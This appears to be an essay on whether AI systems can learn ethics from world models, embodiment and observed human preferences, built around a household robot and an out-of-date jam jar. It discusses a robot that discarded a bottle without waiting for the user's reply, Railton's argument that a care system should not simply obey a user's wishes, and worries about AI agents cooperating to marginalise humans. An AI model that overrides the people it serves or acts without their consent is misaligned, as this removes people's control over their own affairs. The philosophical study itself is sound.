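# Can AI systems learn ethics from a world model, a body and observed human interests?

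## What it would mean for a machine to learn ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how artificial systems could come to behave in morally acceptable ways, and whether they could do so for the right reasons. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a machine could learn to do this without any special moral component. They expect a system that models the world, acts in it and observes what people want to learn to respect human interests in the process, much as children do. Others expect such a system to understand people very well but have no reason to treat them well. Still others think it would misunderstand what people want, or that even if it understood correctly, it should not act on that understanding without asking.

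### The jar

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a household robot that keeps its owner stocked with food. It learns what the owner eats by observation, inspects the fridge and cupboards, checks the "Best Before" dates and puts expired food aside. Suppose such a robot also has to keep the kitchen in order, and its owner is away for a week. At the back of a cupboard, the robot finds a jar of jam four years past its date. For as long as the robot has kept records, the owner has neither eaten from the jar nor thrown it out. Should the robot throw it out?

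The robot has a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world, including the people in it, will change and respond to actions. It predicts the jam's probable condition and what would happen to someone who ate it. The label alone isn't enough, since a "best before" date marks quality and some foods stay safe long after it. The robot is also embodied, meaning it has a physical or simulated body through which it senses and acts, and which may be damaged or run down. It can open the lid, sniff the jam if it has the sensors, and carry the jar to the bin. The robot can therefore destroy the jar itself, whereas a chatbot could only give the owner bad advice about it.

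The owner's past behaviour is also evidence of what the owner wants. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that people arrange their homes partly to their own liking, so the state of a room carries information about their preferences. If a robot enters a room full of unbroken vases, the people there have probably been taking care not to break them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the same reasoning to a carpet. If nobody has walked on it, even though it offers a way to where people are going, the robot should probably keep off it too. By this reasoning, the fact that the jar is still there is evidence for keeping it, though the untouched jam is weak evidence against.

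The robot lacks permission, which is consent that the person affected has actually given. Even if the robot is 99% sure that the owner would say yes, it is only predicting consent that the owner hasn't given.

Robots already meet mild versions of this case. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that began without an instruction from the user. The robot monitored a desk until the user had left, loaded a set of tidying rules and sorted the objects. An empty orange-juice bottle counted as rubbish, while a laptop, a charging power bank and anything of uncertain status had to stay. The robot then messaged the user that it would discard the bottle, and did so without waiting for a reply. The same system has a separate tool for asking the user a question and waiting for the answer, which it used in another run when it found no plain water to bring.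 Notifying the user without waiting for an answer seems fine for an empty bottle. But the jar's status is uncertain, so the same rules would leave it in place, and a robot that never deals with such items isn't keeping the kitchen in order.

Test designers can remove the difficulty in advance. In the tidying tasks of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, a stored "household memory" specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste, whereas nobody has written such instructions for the jar.

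### Preferences and interests

Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what a person chooses. The example of the jar shows how little those choices may tell us about the preference. An owner who has forgotten the jar, one who keeps it because a dead parent made the jam, and one who has been meaning to throw it out would all leave the same record of choices.

Even a correctly identified preference may differ from the person's interests, meaning what is good for them. An owner who hates waste might want to finish the jam, but eating it could make them ill. Philosophers disagree about what makes something good for a person. On some theories, it is whatever the person would want if well informed, which ties interests more closely to preferences. On others, health or friendship is good for people whether they want it or not. On either view, an absent-minded or badly informed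 choice about the jar can go against the owner's interests.

### Four senses of "hard"

People who say ethics is hard for machines can mean at least four things, and an argument that settles one often doesn't settle the others.

**Hard to write down.** *HandMeThat* (2023), a benchmark for robots that interpret human requests, expresses household goals as formulas in first-order logic. Its goal for cleaning up a refrigerator puts rags, cleanser and tableware in the sink and requires of every tray $x$ that

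$$\text{tray}(x) \Rightarrow \text{in}(x,y) \wedge \neg\text{dusty}(x),$$

where $y$ is a refrigerator without stains. The formula is precise and contains no term for food. A robot could satisfy it with every jar of food in the bin. As Shah and colleagues note, a designer has to specify what to do and also the much larger space of what not to do, and people forget the prohibitions because their surroundings already comply with them. The obvious repair is a rule against damage. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of robot decision-making, includes one among its household rules, with an exception for "authorised disposal". For the jar everything now hangs on the word "authorised", and someone still has to decide whether silence authorises anything.

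Perhaps the robot can learn from experience what nobody managed to write down, though this is hard. Chai and Railton concede that a person's behaviour is consistent with many different beliefs and preferences, but they reply that humans face the same problem with each other and still manage to communicate, keep agreements and stay friends for decades. This seems right as a general reply, but some of the gaps are quite specific. In one of the simulated rooms that Shah and colleagues built, the vase stood far from any route that Alice, the simulated human, would sensibly have taken. Given Alice's starting position, the algorithm inferred almost nothing from the vase being intact, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. An intact object is evidence of care only if its owner had a real chance of destroying it, so the survival of a jar at the back of a cupboard is very weak evidence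 if the owner hasn't looked there for four years.

It is hard to make a system act on what it knows about ethics. A robot might work out exactly what its owner would mind and do it anyway, because its goals give the owner's feelings no weight. Such a robot would know what its owner minds without caring about it. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes a system that models people's inner states from their behaviour and gives their goals intrinsic weight when it compares courses of action. That system would care in a functional sense, whether or not it felt anything.

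Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, provide some evidence that instructions alone may not get a model to give each value the right weight. They generated about 8,700 household scenes, including one in which a robot is clearing a storage area for donation or disposal while a woman lingers over a box of mementos. They asked ten vision-language models, which take both images and text, to choose the robot's next action. By default, the models leaned towards safety and away from privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their leanings, they chose wrongly about 80% of the time. That figure probably overstates how often models fail to act on a value they understand, since Han and colleagues trace part of the failure to models that could not match actions to the value.

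Moral competence is hard to verify. It is the capacity to produce morally acceptable outputs because of the considerations that make them right, whereas moral performance is producing such outputs for whatever reason. Suppose the robot leaves the jar alone and asks about it when the owner gets home. This is good moral performance, but a robot would perform just as well if it left the jar because its arm was too short, or if its training data happened to contain this example. "You can perform well but not understand," the philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news outlet, about a *Nature* paper May wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses what that paper calls the "facsimile problem", in which an evaluator can't easily tell whether a model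 is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which sounds closer to performance. But they too object to tests that ignore a model's reasoning and reward it for predicting the verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, worry that existing evaluations may miss the reasoning that real deployments need. May and co-authors propose varying the details of a case. An evaluator could change who made the jam, then change the day of the week, and check that only the first change affects the robot's answer.

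These four difficulties are separate from the "hard problem" of consciousness, the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processes come with any experience at all. A robot could handle the jar well, and for the right reasons in the functional sense, before anybody had answered that question, and a robot with a rich inner life could still throw the jar away out of spite. Freire and colleagues also treat consciousness separately from moral competence, which they distinguish from moral agency (acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility) and from moral status (whether the system can itself be harmed or otherwise warrants moral consideration). Some philosophers hold that real concern for others requires feeling. If they are right, consciousness matters to whether a machine can care, though the two questions remain distinct.

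### Where the "ought" comes from

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morals move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how. On the usual reading, his point is that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Suppose the jar is four years past its date, the jam would probably make the owner ill, and the owner has never touched it. It doesn't follow that the robot ought to throw the jar away until someone adds a premise such as "the robot ought to protect the owner from illness". More facts of the same sort don't help, even facts about morality, since "most people think one ought to throw out spoiled food" is still a fact about what people think. A machine that learns by prediction learns facts like these, but Hume's argument doesn't prove that no machine will ever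 learn ethics, because it concerns only what follows logically from what. Children also start from experience, and they come to hold that some things ought to be done, whether through upbringing, sympathy, an inherited disposition or some mixture of these. Hume's argument leaves open whether designers would have to build whatever makes this possible into a machine on purpose, or whether it tends to arrive with general intelligence, as Railton thinks.

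In the earliest proposals, people put the "ought" in by hand. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot first to prevent harm to humans, then to obey them, then to preserve itself. The laws give very little guidance about the jar. Leaving the jam could let the owner come to harm, throwing away a keepsake could also harm the owner, and nobody has given an order to obey. More serious projects tried to encode a moral theory in a symbolic programming language. They had the refrigerator formula's problem on a larger scale, since someone had to specify in advance which features of which situations matter. Chai and Railton add that even a good principle needs an agent able to recognise where it applies. They argue that agents acquire this skill through practice and that nobody can formalise it as further rules. They also think no fixed set of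 "guardrails" would be enough, partly because norms vary with culture and context.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, write that until recently researchers saw only a few routes to moral understanding in machines. They could program a moral theory, have the machine learn values from revealed preferences, or hope to discover a functional equivalent of human moral learning. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, reached it by another route. Developers trained them to predict enormous quantities of text, tuned them to follow instructions, and then rewarded the answers that human raters preferred. The resulting models could reason about harm and property, though no programmer had to encode a definition of either.

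Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four abilities, which are easy to see in the kitchen:

- identifying the relevant facts (the date, the untouched jam, the absent owner)
- turning them into moral considerations (a risk to health, somebody else's property)
- weighing the considerations against each other
- recommending an action that fits the weighing, such as setting the jar aside and asking later

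Researchers still disagree about how well models do this on difficult cases, but a machine that could do any of it from general training was a large change. Roboticists soon used this ability. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (2023) opens with a robot that has to clear a desk with a carefully built Lego sports car on it. Asking the owner is burdensome, so the robot asks a language model whether tidying the car away would be appropriate, and takes a closer picture if something blocks the view. The robot left the car intact, threw out a browning, half-eaten banana and kept an unopened can of yerba mate. These choices are sensible, but they rest on what people in general would want, with no input from the desk's owner.

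### Four views and four questions

Now that machines can talk sensibly about jars and Lego cars, the argument has moved from whether they can acquire moral knowledge to what else they would need. Railton holds that a system learns ethics along with general understanding, because modelling other agents and cooperating with them already takes much of what ethics requires. Others hold that ethical concern needs a body with something at stake, and that a system that cannot be hurt has no basis for minding when others are. A third group, mostly computer scientists, holds that machines can infer human interests from what people do. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers and serves their underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. Many AI safety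 researchers regard understanding human values as the easier half of the problem. They appeal to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so that a robot could understand its owner perfectly and still pursue a different goal.

The four views part on four questions:

- How well do AI models understand ethics, beyond giving acceptable answers in familiar cases?
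- Does understanding bring concern, or could the robot know that the owner would grieve for the jar and be unmoved?
- Do people's choices show their interests, when forgetting a jar and treasuring it look the same from outside?
- When, if ever, can knowledge of a person's interests stand in for their permission?

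## The view that ethics is learned along with general understanding

By the age of four, most children can tell a harmful act from one that only breaks a rule, and they treat the harmful one as more serious. In many societies, adults give them little direct moral instruction. Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks children learn this distinction much as they learn language or how objects fall, by building models that predict what will happen next. If so, a machine that learns by prediction might also learn ethics.

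Railton hopes a machine could acquire a reliable capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. His case that it could learn to detect those features is much stronger than his case that it could learn to respond appropriately.

### Predicting people

Railton's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An infant depends on adults for nearly everything, so she needs to predict what they will do.
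2. What adults do depends on what they want and believe, so good predictions require a model of their wants and beliefs.
3. Those wants and beliefs often differ from her own, so the model has to represent them from a standpoint other than hers.
4. She can gather the evidence for such a model only if she trusts people, and cooperates with them, before she knows whether they deserve it.
5. A child who models other people's goals and cooperates by default is already responsive to harm and fairness.

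Railton compares learning ethics to learning language. Linguists long argued that children hear too little speech to learn grammar from it, and so must be born with a grammar module. Railton replies that infants overhear a great deal of speech and have plenty of computing power to apply to it. Infants also learn to pick a voice out of a noisy room and work out what an adult is pointing at, and an inborn grammar wouldn't help with either. Programs with no built-in grammar have learned language from large bodies of text, which suggests that general-purpose learning can achieve a great deal. Railton suspects that children don't need an inborn moral module either.

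He bases the need to model people on the "Good Regulator Theorem" of control theory, which holds that an ideally effective and efficient regulator of a system must use a model of that system. An infant trying to get fed and comforted is regulating her surroundings, and the most important things in them are people. By nine months infants can discern a person's goal from behaviour, and by sixteen months they can connect means to goals and follow someone else's attention. An infant may start by assuming that others are like her, but this leads to bad predictions whenever someone wants or believes something different. Children then learn, in order, that other people can have different motives, have different beliefs, hold false beliefs and hide their feelings.

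Foraging animals similarly keep two maps of space, one centred on themselves and one with no centre, and use both to plan routes. Railton thinks that infants build a social map with no centre by watching how adults treat third parties. His earlier article *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) gives an example of why this is useful. A child who is currently an adult's favourite still benefits from noticing that the adult plays favourites, because favourites change.

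The same article lists six features that rival moral theories share. Moral thinking is impartial, general, consistent and independent of special authority; it guides thought and action; and it counts harm and benefit to others as important in their own right. An accurate model of people would have several of these features for purely practical reasons. It would correct for the modeller's position, treat like cases alike and track what hurts whom. But a con artist also needs an accurate model of people, and having one doesn't make him care about the harm he can predict with it.

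### Trust before evidence

Railton explains the step from the model to decent behaviour mostly through trust and cooperation. An infant can't check whether her eyes or memory are reliable without using them, so she has to rely on them first and correct them later. Railton compares this to cooperating on the first turn of a game with no guarantee that the other player will do the same. If she refused to trust her faculties at all, she would avoid false beliefs but would have no beliefs.

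The same goes for people. An infant who withheld trust until adults had proved trustworthy would miss the experiences that could show they were. Her default trust is "defeasible", meaning that bad experience can overturn it, and it becomes more selective as she learns who is competent and who means well. Railton extends the point to cooperation. A shared language survives only because enough speakers are sincere and helpful to make listening worthwhile. Human two-year-olds solve problems alone about as well as chimpanzees of the same age, but the children spontaneously join others in a task and share the proceeds, which even adult chimpanzees don't do. Railton therefore counts the ability to start and sustain cooperation as a basic faculty of learning, alongside perception and memory. He applies this to machines too, arguing that a community of self-driving cars that pool their data will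 learn to drive safely in more situations than cars that each hoard data for advantage.

There is some evidence that children behave as this account predicts. In their second year, toddlers who can barely walk will try to help an adult stranger finish a failed task, without encouragement or reward. After succeeding at a joint task with a new partner, they share what they gained. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist rules they see as harmful or unfair. Peter Railton illustrated this with the example of a substitute teacher in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020). Children will raise a hand before speaking if the teacher tells them to, but if they are told to jab the next child with a pencil before speaking, they refuse and explain that it would hurt the other child. From about six, some children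 in meat-eating families become vegetarians and cite the suffering of animals. Railton adds that children who are better at modelling other minds tend to get on better with their peers, even after researchers control for other abilities.

Railton finds further support in brain imaging. Reviews of many studies find that moral judgement relies heavily on the "default network", a set of connected regions that people also use to remember events, imagine possible futures and infer what others are thinking. This is what one would expect if moral judgement drew on general abilities. He warns that it is much too early for firm conclusions. The overlap is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same regions could help someone imagine a rival's disappointment as well as a friend's.

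### Runaway trolleys in the classroom

Railton's most original evidence comes from his own lectures. For years he has given undergraduates "trolley problems", which they answer confidentially on wireless keypads. In each one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the student can save them, but one other person will die as a result. He also asks students whether they would trust a roommate more, less or the same after learning that the roommate had intervened in this way.

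| Case | The intervention | Should one do it? | Trust in a roommate who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it kills one worker | About 80% yes | Mostly unchanged |
| Loop | Divert it onto a loop that leads back to the five, where one large worker's body stops it | About 80% yes | Mostly unchanged |
| Wave | Wave the five off the track; another worker follows the same signal onto the track and dies | 70–90% yes | Mostly unchanged |
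| Footbridge | Push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path | About 75% no | 70–80% would trust the roommate less |
| Beckon | Beckon a large man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley | 60–70% no | Much the same as Footbridge |

Philosophers first tried to explain the difference between Switch and Footbridge with a rule against using a person as a mere means. Loop is a problem for this rule, because the large worker's body saves the five and most students still approve. Some psychologists proposed instead that people recoil from killing with their own muscles, but students also object in Beckon, where nobody touches the man. The 2017 article adds a case called Bus, in which the only way to stop a suicide bomber from boarding is to shove a large man onto him, which kills both and saves five passengers. The shove was approved by 70% of 42 students. An objection to luring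 someone to his death with a gesture doesn't explain the response to Beckon either, because students don't object to this in Wave.

The trust answers sort all five cases in the table correctly. In Railton's explanation, students imagine the action and ask what kind of person would do it, whether they could do it themselves, and how others would react, rather than looking up a rule. He also asks how they would expect to feel if they approached the victim's family afterwards. In Switch, Loop and Wave, they mostly expect regret and guilt, with some hope of being understood. In Footbridge and Beckon, they expect regret and shame, with little or no understanding, which suggests they think the act would reveal a defect of character. If this is right, moral intuition is the output of a learned model of people, and it could be as detailed as a native speaker's sense of grammar and as hard to put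 into words. A machine could then have moral intuitions without anyone having written down the principles behind them.

Railton warns that these are "hardly controlled experiments" and calls the results suggestive only. He also notes in the 2017 article that students who answered several cases in one session may have tried to be consistent. A more serious problem is that the students' moral judgements could have determined their trust answers. Students who think it wrong to push the man would naturally trust a roommate less for pushing him, and the two percentages for Footbridge are nearly the same. There is a little evidence that trust and moral judgement can differ, since about 35% of students would beckon but only about 5% would trust a roommate more for it. However, those who approve might leave their trust unchanged. A defender of rules could also argue that the ban on using people as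 means gets Switch, Wave, Footbridge and Beckon right, so a more complicated version might handle Loop and Bus as well.

Railton's polls on self-driving cars seem to me better evidence, because they remove the human agent from the case. He asked whether designers should program a car to swerve away from five pedestrians when this would kill one bystander, and whether they should do so when it would kill the car's passenger. Over several years, approval of the first stayed at 70–80%, while approval of the second rose from 35% to 65%. Railton suggests that students at first treated the car as a sort of person, and later came to see its programming as a matter of general policy that doesn't reflect on anyone's character. But he compared different students in different years, and the public heard a great deal about self-driving cars over that period.

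### Could someone take the ethics out again?

If engineers built a general intelligence first and added moral principles afterwards, someone could later remove the principles without making the machine any less clever. Railton thinks that if ethical sensitivity instead developed from the same source as the rest of a system's understanding, nobody could easily remove it without seriously impairing the system's general intelligence and problem-solving. He presents this as a possibility that depends on such a source existing, and his account does not require the machine to have feelings. As suggestive support, he cites research linking psychopathy to poorer attention and foresight.

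He also mentions the awkward case of people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who may be quite intelligent by ordinary measures and do well for years by exploiting others. He answers that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one, and that no known human community consists mainly of Machiavellians. I think this is true, but it shows only that a community needs many cooperative members to learn well, not that any particular member must be cooperative. A machine with access to everything that cooperative people have written could be in the Machiavellian's position, benefiting from the community without being disposed to sustain it.

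How easily ethics could be removed from a system also depends on whether that means removing its ability to detect harm or the weight it gives to harm. A system that couldn't detect harm to people would be worse at predicting their behavior. It is much less clear whether a system that stopped giving harm any weight would also get worse at solving problems.

### Learning about people and learning from them

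In the argument so far, the child works out morality from what she observes, much as a scientist would. In *Is Morality a Gadget?* (2019), Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, questions how much the child works out for herself. Heyes wrote before Railton's 2020 chapter, and she criticizes the research field of "moral learning", in which he is a leading figure. She admires the field's emphasis on general-purpose learning but complains that it fails to distinguish two ways of learning in a social world.

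Children learn to recognise faces by looking at faces. They are learning *about* other people, who need not be able to recognise faces themselves. To learn to read aloud, however, a child has to hear the right sounds while looking at the right words, and only someone who can already read will supply those sounds. The child learns *from* that person, in Heyes's sense, because the reader's competence passes to the child.

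Children could learn morality both by watching adults and by seeing how adults react to them. A child in a society where people bow to their elders might work out whom to bow to by watching, even if the adults are only bowing from habit. She might also try a bow and see whether the adults look pleased. In that case she is learning from them, whether or not they mean to teach her, because their pleasure depends on a norm they already hold. Heyes describes morality as "leaking" out of adults in this way. Adults can also pass on unwelcome norms. In a study by Chalik and Rhodes, parents talked through a picture book with their four-year-olds and mentioned fairness more often when explaining why people should help members of their own group. They were hinting, probably without realizing it, that moral obligations apply only within the group.

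This matters for machines because a system that only watches people is mostly learning about them. It could predict perfectly which acts will make a father frown without the frown affecting its own conduct. Heyes argues that approval and disapproval can shape children even if they don't interpret them as messages. Rats and pigeons keep repeating rewarded behavior long after the rewards stop, especially if the rewards were occasional. Language models are shaped in a comparable way when human raters judge their answers during training, but someone has to design that stage, and its results depend on the raters' values. If children acquire much of their morality through approval and disapproval, then learning to predict teaches less of it than Railton's argument suggests.

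Heyes also weakens some of the evidence from infants. In one experiment, babies of six to ten months watched one shape help another up a hill and a third shape push it back down, and they tended to reach for the helper. Railton relied on this line of research in 2017, but Heyes reports that only 37% of experiments by other researchers have found the preference. She accepts that toddlers help strangers, but points out that psychologists tend to treat early helping as inborn without asking where the toddlers could have learned it. The refusals of three- and four-year-olds are more robust, but children that age have had years of adult reactions, so we can't tell from the refusals how much a child worked out alone. Heyes wants researchers to spend more time observing what children experience at home. Railton commented on a draft of her paper, and she notes that he dissented in many of his comments.

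### Who picks the community?

John Symons, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, raises a different objection in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book that contains Railton's chapter. He takes Railton to assume that one becomes a moral agent by conforming to the judgements and practices of a moral community. He argues that mature moral thinking includes the ability to criticise one's community, and that observing what people do will never reveal whether they are right to do it.

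This seems to misread Railton. The child who won't use her pencil as a weapon is defying the nearest authority, and the young vegetarian is defying the whole family. Railton says explicitly that designers shouldn't model machine ethics on alignment with the preferences of the people a machine happens to meet, because children don't learn ethics that way.

Symons's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that someone has to choose the environment in which an artificial learner grows up, and this choice is already a moral decision. Symons asks whether we should let a young AI learn its racial politics from 4Chan or Stormfront. If not, someone has judged those sites to be bad places to learn before the AI has learned anything. Giving the system a body and a real social setting wouldn't avoid the problem, since some settings are better than others at producing decent adults. Symons concludes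 that artificial moral learners need morally sensitive teachers who can question their own community's norms.

Railton had already conceded part of this in the 2017 article, where he writes that a learner of this kind can represent social reality only as well as its sample of experience allows, and that children in a prejudiced society learn its prejudices, often including those against their own group. His remedy is better experience. Bias tends to fall when people from different groups work together towards a common goal, and attitudes to gay people changed quickly once straight people knew how many of their colleagues and friends were gay. This is an encouraging precedent, but the change depended on people who made great personal sacrifices by coming out in the face of strong social sanctions. Someone would have to correct a machine's training data, and they would need some idea of what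 a less biased sample would look like.

### An upbringing for machines

By 2026 Railton was asking for something close to what Symons had in mind. In a paper written in 2025 and updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton observe that a long process of selection favoured pro-social capacities and emotions in humans. Developers instead train AI agents from scratch on data that humans produced, which doesn't give the agents anything analogous to our underlying dispositions. Chai and Railton call the creation of many capable, autonomous agents without such dispositions "a problem of unknown dimensions". They want developers to think about "curricular learning" for AI agents, and say that the agents' "upbringing" needs as much attention as that of children. They don't supply the curriculum, and they say that research on which kinds of training would work is only beginning.

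I think this concession changes the original claim quite a lot. In 2020 Railton asked how machines might become social agents if they were "equipped with" curiosity and default trust or cooperativeness. He called these a relatively modest set of starting assumptions, and they may be modest for an infant. But the argument that a machine able to model people will treat them well depends mostly on these assumptions, and the later paper says that machines don't have the human version. So we can't expect a machine to learn ethics simply by coming to understand the world. Training may give it that understanding, but someone has to supply the cooperative disposition, and could leave it out or get it wrong.

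A weaker version of the claim about removal still holds. A disposition that developers put in early, and that shapes everything the system learns afterwards, might be very hard to remove, much as it is hard to make an adult forget their first language. But this would be true of machines trained in that way, not of general intelligence as such.

Heyes thinks psychologists overrate the evidence for inborn morality. If she is right, Chai and Railton may have conceded too much of a head start to infants over machines. Human decency may owe less to genes and more to years of adults' approval and disapproval, in which case it already shows how much a good upbringing can do.

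Chai and Railton reject alignment with the wishes of whoever is using the system as the aim of this upbringing, because some users are malicious and a perfectly obedient machine would help them too. We don't raise children to obey every adult, since some adults are abusive. Railton gave the Future of Life Institute a milder example, in which an elderly person asks a care system not to report a worrying vital sign to the doctor. He wouldn't want the system simply to adopt that preference, though he admits that a system that judges for itself could get it wrong.

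Chai and Railton would align AI agents with core ethical and epistemic principles instead. These include limits on harm, coercion, deception and breaking agreements, and support for cooperation, reciprocity and basic rights. They choose principles that people widely accept within and across cultures. They acknowledge that wide acceptance doesn't make a principle correct, and that radical minorities have often turned out to be right, but they see no other feasible basis for training. Symons's worry about conformity applies more strongly here than to the 2020 chapter.

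Chai and Railton say that a full explanation of why a machine would care about these principles depends on its reward function, but they also offer a general reason from social contract theory. Any agent with goals needs freedom, security and resources to pursue them, so it has an interest in a society that restrains domination and deception. They argue that a superintelligence seeking dominance would threaten other AI agents as much as it would threaten humans, which gives those agents a reason to help stop it.

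This argument works best among agents who can help or hurt one another. It gives AI agents a reason to restrain each other, but they could do that under terms that leave humans out. Chai and Railton worry that AI agents might come to cooperate in ways that marginalise us, and they suggest giving these agents a growing part in the decisions that affect them, so that they have a stake in shared institutions. The motive also differs from the one Railton found in children. The child refuses to jab her neighbour because it would hurt him. A machine motivated only by the contract would refuse because it benefits when everyone refrains, and it would lose that reason once it was strong enough that nobody could retaliate.

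## The view that ethical concern needs a body with something at stake

The child who refuses to jab her neighbour with a pencil knows roughly what a jab feels like. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think her concern for him depends on having a body that hurts, tires and heals. On their view, a machine without anything like such a body could know that people disapprove of jabbing, but it wouldn't mind doing it.

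People who hold this view often conflate three claims, about skill, sentience and vulnerability. The first is that an agent needs a body to learn what situations call for. The second is that only a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure and pain, can be a moral agent. The third is that nothing can matter to an agent that has nothing to lose. A machine could have skill, sentience or vulnerability without the other two. A factory robot may move its arms skilfully but have no stake in whether anyone repairs them, while a simulated creature that has to find food before its energy runs out has a good deal at stake but no physical body.

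### What a body teaches

Francisco Varela, a Chilean biologist who helped found the study of embodied cognition, argued in *Ethical Know-How* (1999) that ethical behaviour is largely a skill. He thought philosophers had paid too much attention to deliberation, because most decent behaviour is immediate. When someone trips in the street, for example, a passer-by reaches out to help before thinking about duty. Varela compared this to other kinds of expertise, in which beginners follow rules until they have enough skill to see what to do without them.

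Varela argues that acting well mostly depends on a trained ability to see what a situation calls for, and that agents acquire this ability by acting in situations and finding out what happens. If so, a system that has only read about people will lack it. To support the second claim, Varela cites an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark except for periods in the light when some walked about, pulling the others in a carriage. Both groups saw much the same things. When the researchers released them, the walkers behaved normally, but the passengers bumped into objects and fell off edges as if they were blind.

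If Varela is right, a large collection of labelled moral judgements would be a poor way to teach a machine ethics, even though labelled photographs taught computers to recognise cats. A machine might learn better from ordinary work, such as household chores, with people telling it what they would rather it had done. They could keep their corrections simple at first, as parents do when they tell a small child never to hit anyone and leave self-defence for later. But this only works if the learner already wants to get the norms right. Children seem to want this, but the argument about skill doesn't explain how to make a machine want it.

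The second premise also looks weaker now than it did in 1999. Language models have learned a great deal about what situations call for from text written by people with bodies, and the desk-clearing robot that spared the Lego car relied on a language model. These models still have some gaps. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a model that mistook a pattern of dots for a constellation, though people easily recognise it as a human figure. A later model did better, but small rotations could still cause errors. The researchers expect more training and better architectures to fix failures like this.

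Kadambi and colleagues think that, more fundamentally, models lack "internal embodiment", meaning that they don't keep track of their own inner condition as animals do with hunger and temperature. Most research on embodied AI is about external embodiment, such as moving around and handling objects. That research could produce a robot that is very skilful, even at reading people's bodies, but has no reason to use its skill well.

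### Does a moral agent have to feel?

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines one that gives to charity and protects the vulnerable but never feels guilt or pity. Véliz thinks algorithms are something like this, and argues that neither they nor the zombies are moral agents. The argument runs roughly as follows:

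1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons, and not merely in line with them.
2. To act for the reason that something hurts, an agent must understand what hurting is, which takes some experience of pain.
3. The reason also has to move the agent. Véliz follows Hume in holding that beliefs alone don't do this, and that moral motivation needs sentiments or passions.
4. Algorithms feel nothing, so they can neither understand such reasons nor feel their pull.
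5. Therefore algorithms are not moral agents, however well they behave.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie gets off. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave. On this view, an agent needn't have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labour, but an agent that has felt nothing at all can only follow proxies. For example, a programmer might tell it not to make people cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children until somebody added an exception.

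Véliz also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, we will excuse the people who built them. This is a good reason to keep holding designers responsible, but it doesn't bear on whether a machine could act for moral reasons. Véliz's 2021 claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons is less convincing now, because users do something very like this with language models all the time. Véliz could reply that the model is still only processing an input.

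Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies to the second and third premises. We usually think about someone else's pain by using a third-person concept of pain, without feeling the pain ourselves. That concept includes the facts that people want pain to stop, that it changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. A machine could have all of this and lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. Semler thinks the third-person concept would be enough for the machine to know its obligations and how to fulfil them.

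As for motivation, many philosophers who follow Hume define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. A state could do that without feeling like anything, so Hume's premise might be true and a machine could still satisfy it. Semler accepts that feelings usually help to motivate humans, but warns against concluding that they are necessary. People sometimes make moral decisions with detachment, or against their feelings.

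Railton makes a related point about empathy. The system he describes, which gives weight to other people's goals, could simulate what they are going through without "reliving the experience". He compares this to translating the French line "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" A program that has never felt nostalgic could still work out that "the snows of yesteryear" is a better translation than "the snows of previous years".

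Véliz's best evidence on the other side probably comes from psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can tell you what other people consider wrong, but seem to feel no guilt about doing it. Semler suggests that they may simply be bad moral agents. Psychopaths are also sentient, as Véliz accepts, so sentience can't be sufficient for moral concern. Véliz claims only that it is necessary, and points to research in which the more callous psychopaths tended to tolerate more pain. But psychopaths lack both the feelings and the motive that normally comes with them. To show that the feeling itself is necessary, we would need a case in which the motive was present without it, and Véliz and Semler disagree about whether such a case is possible.

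### Citizens and companies without feelings

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, use political philosophy to reach a conclusion close to Semler's. John Rawls held that having two "moral powers" makes someone a person for the purposes of political justice. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, which means being able to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. The second is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience.

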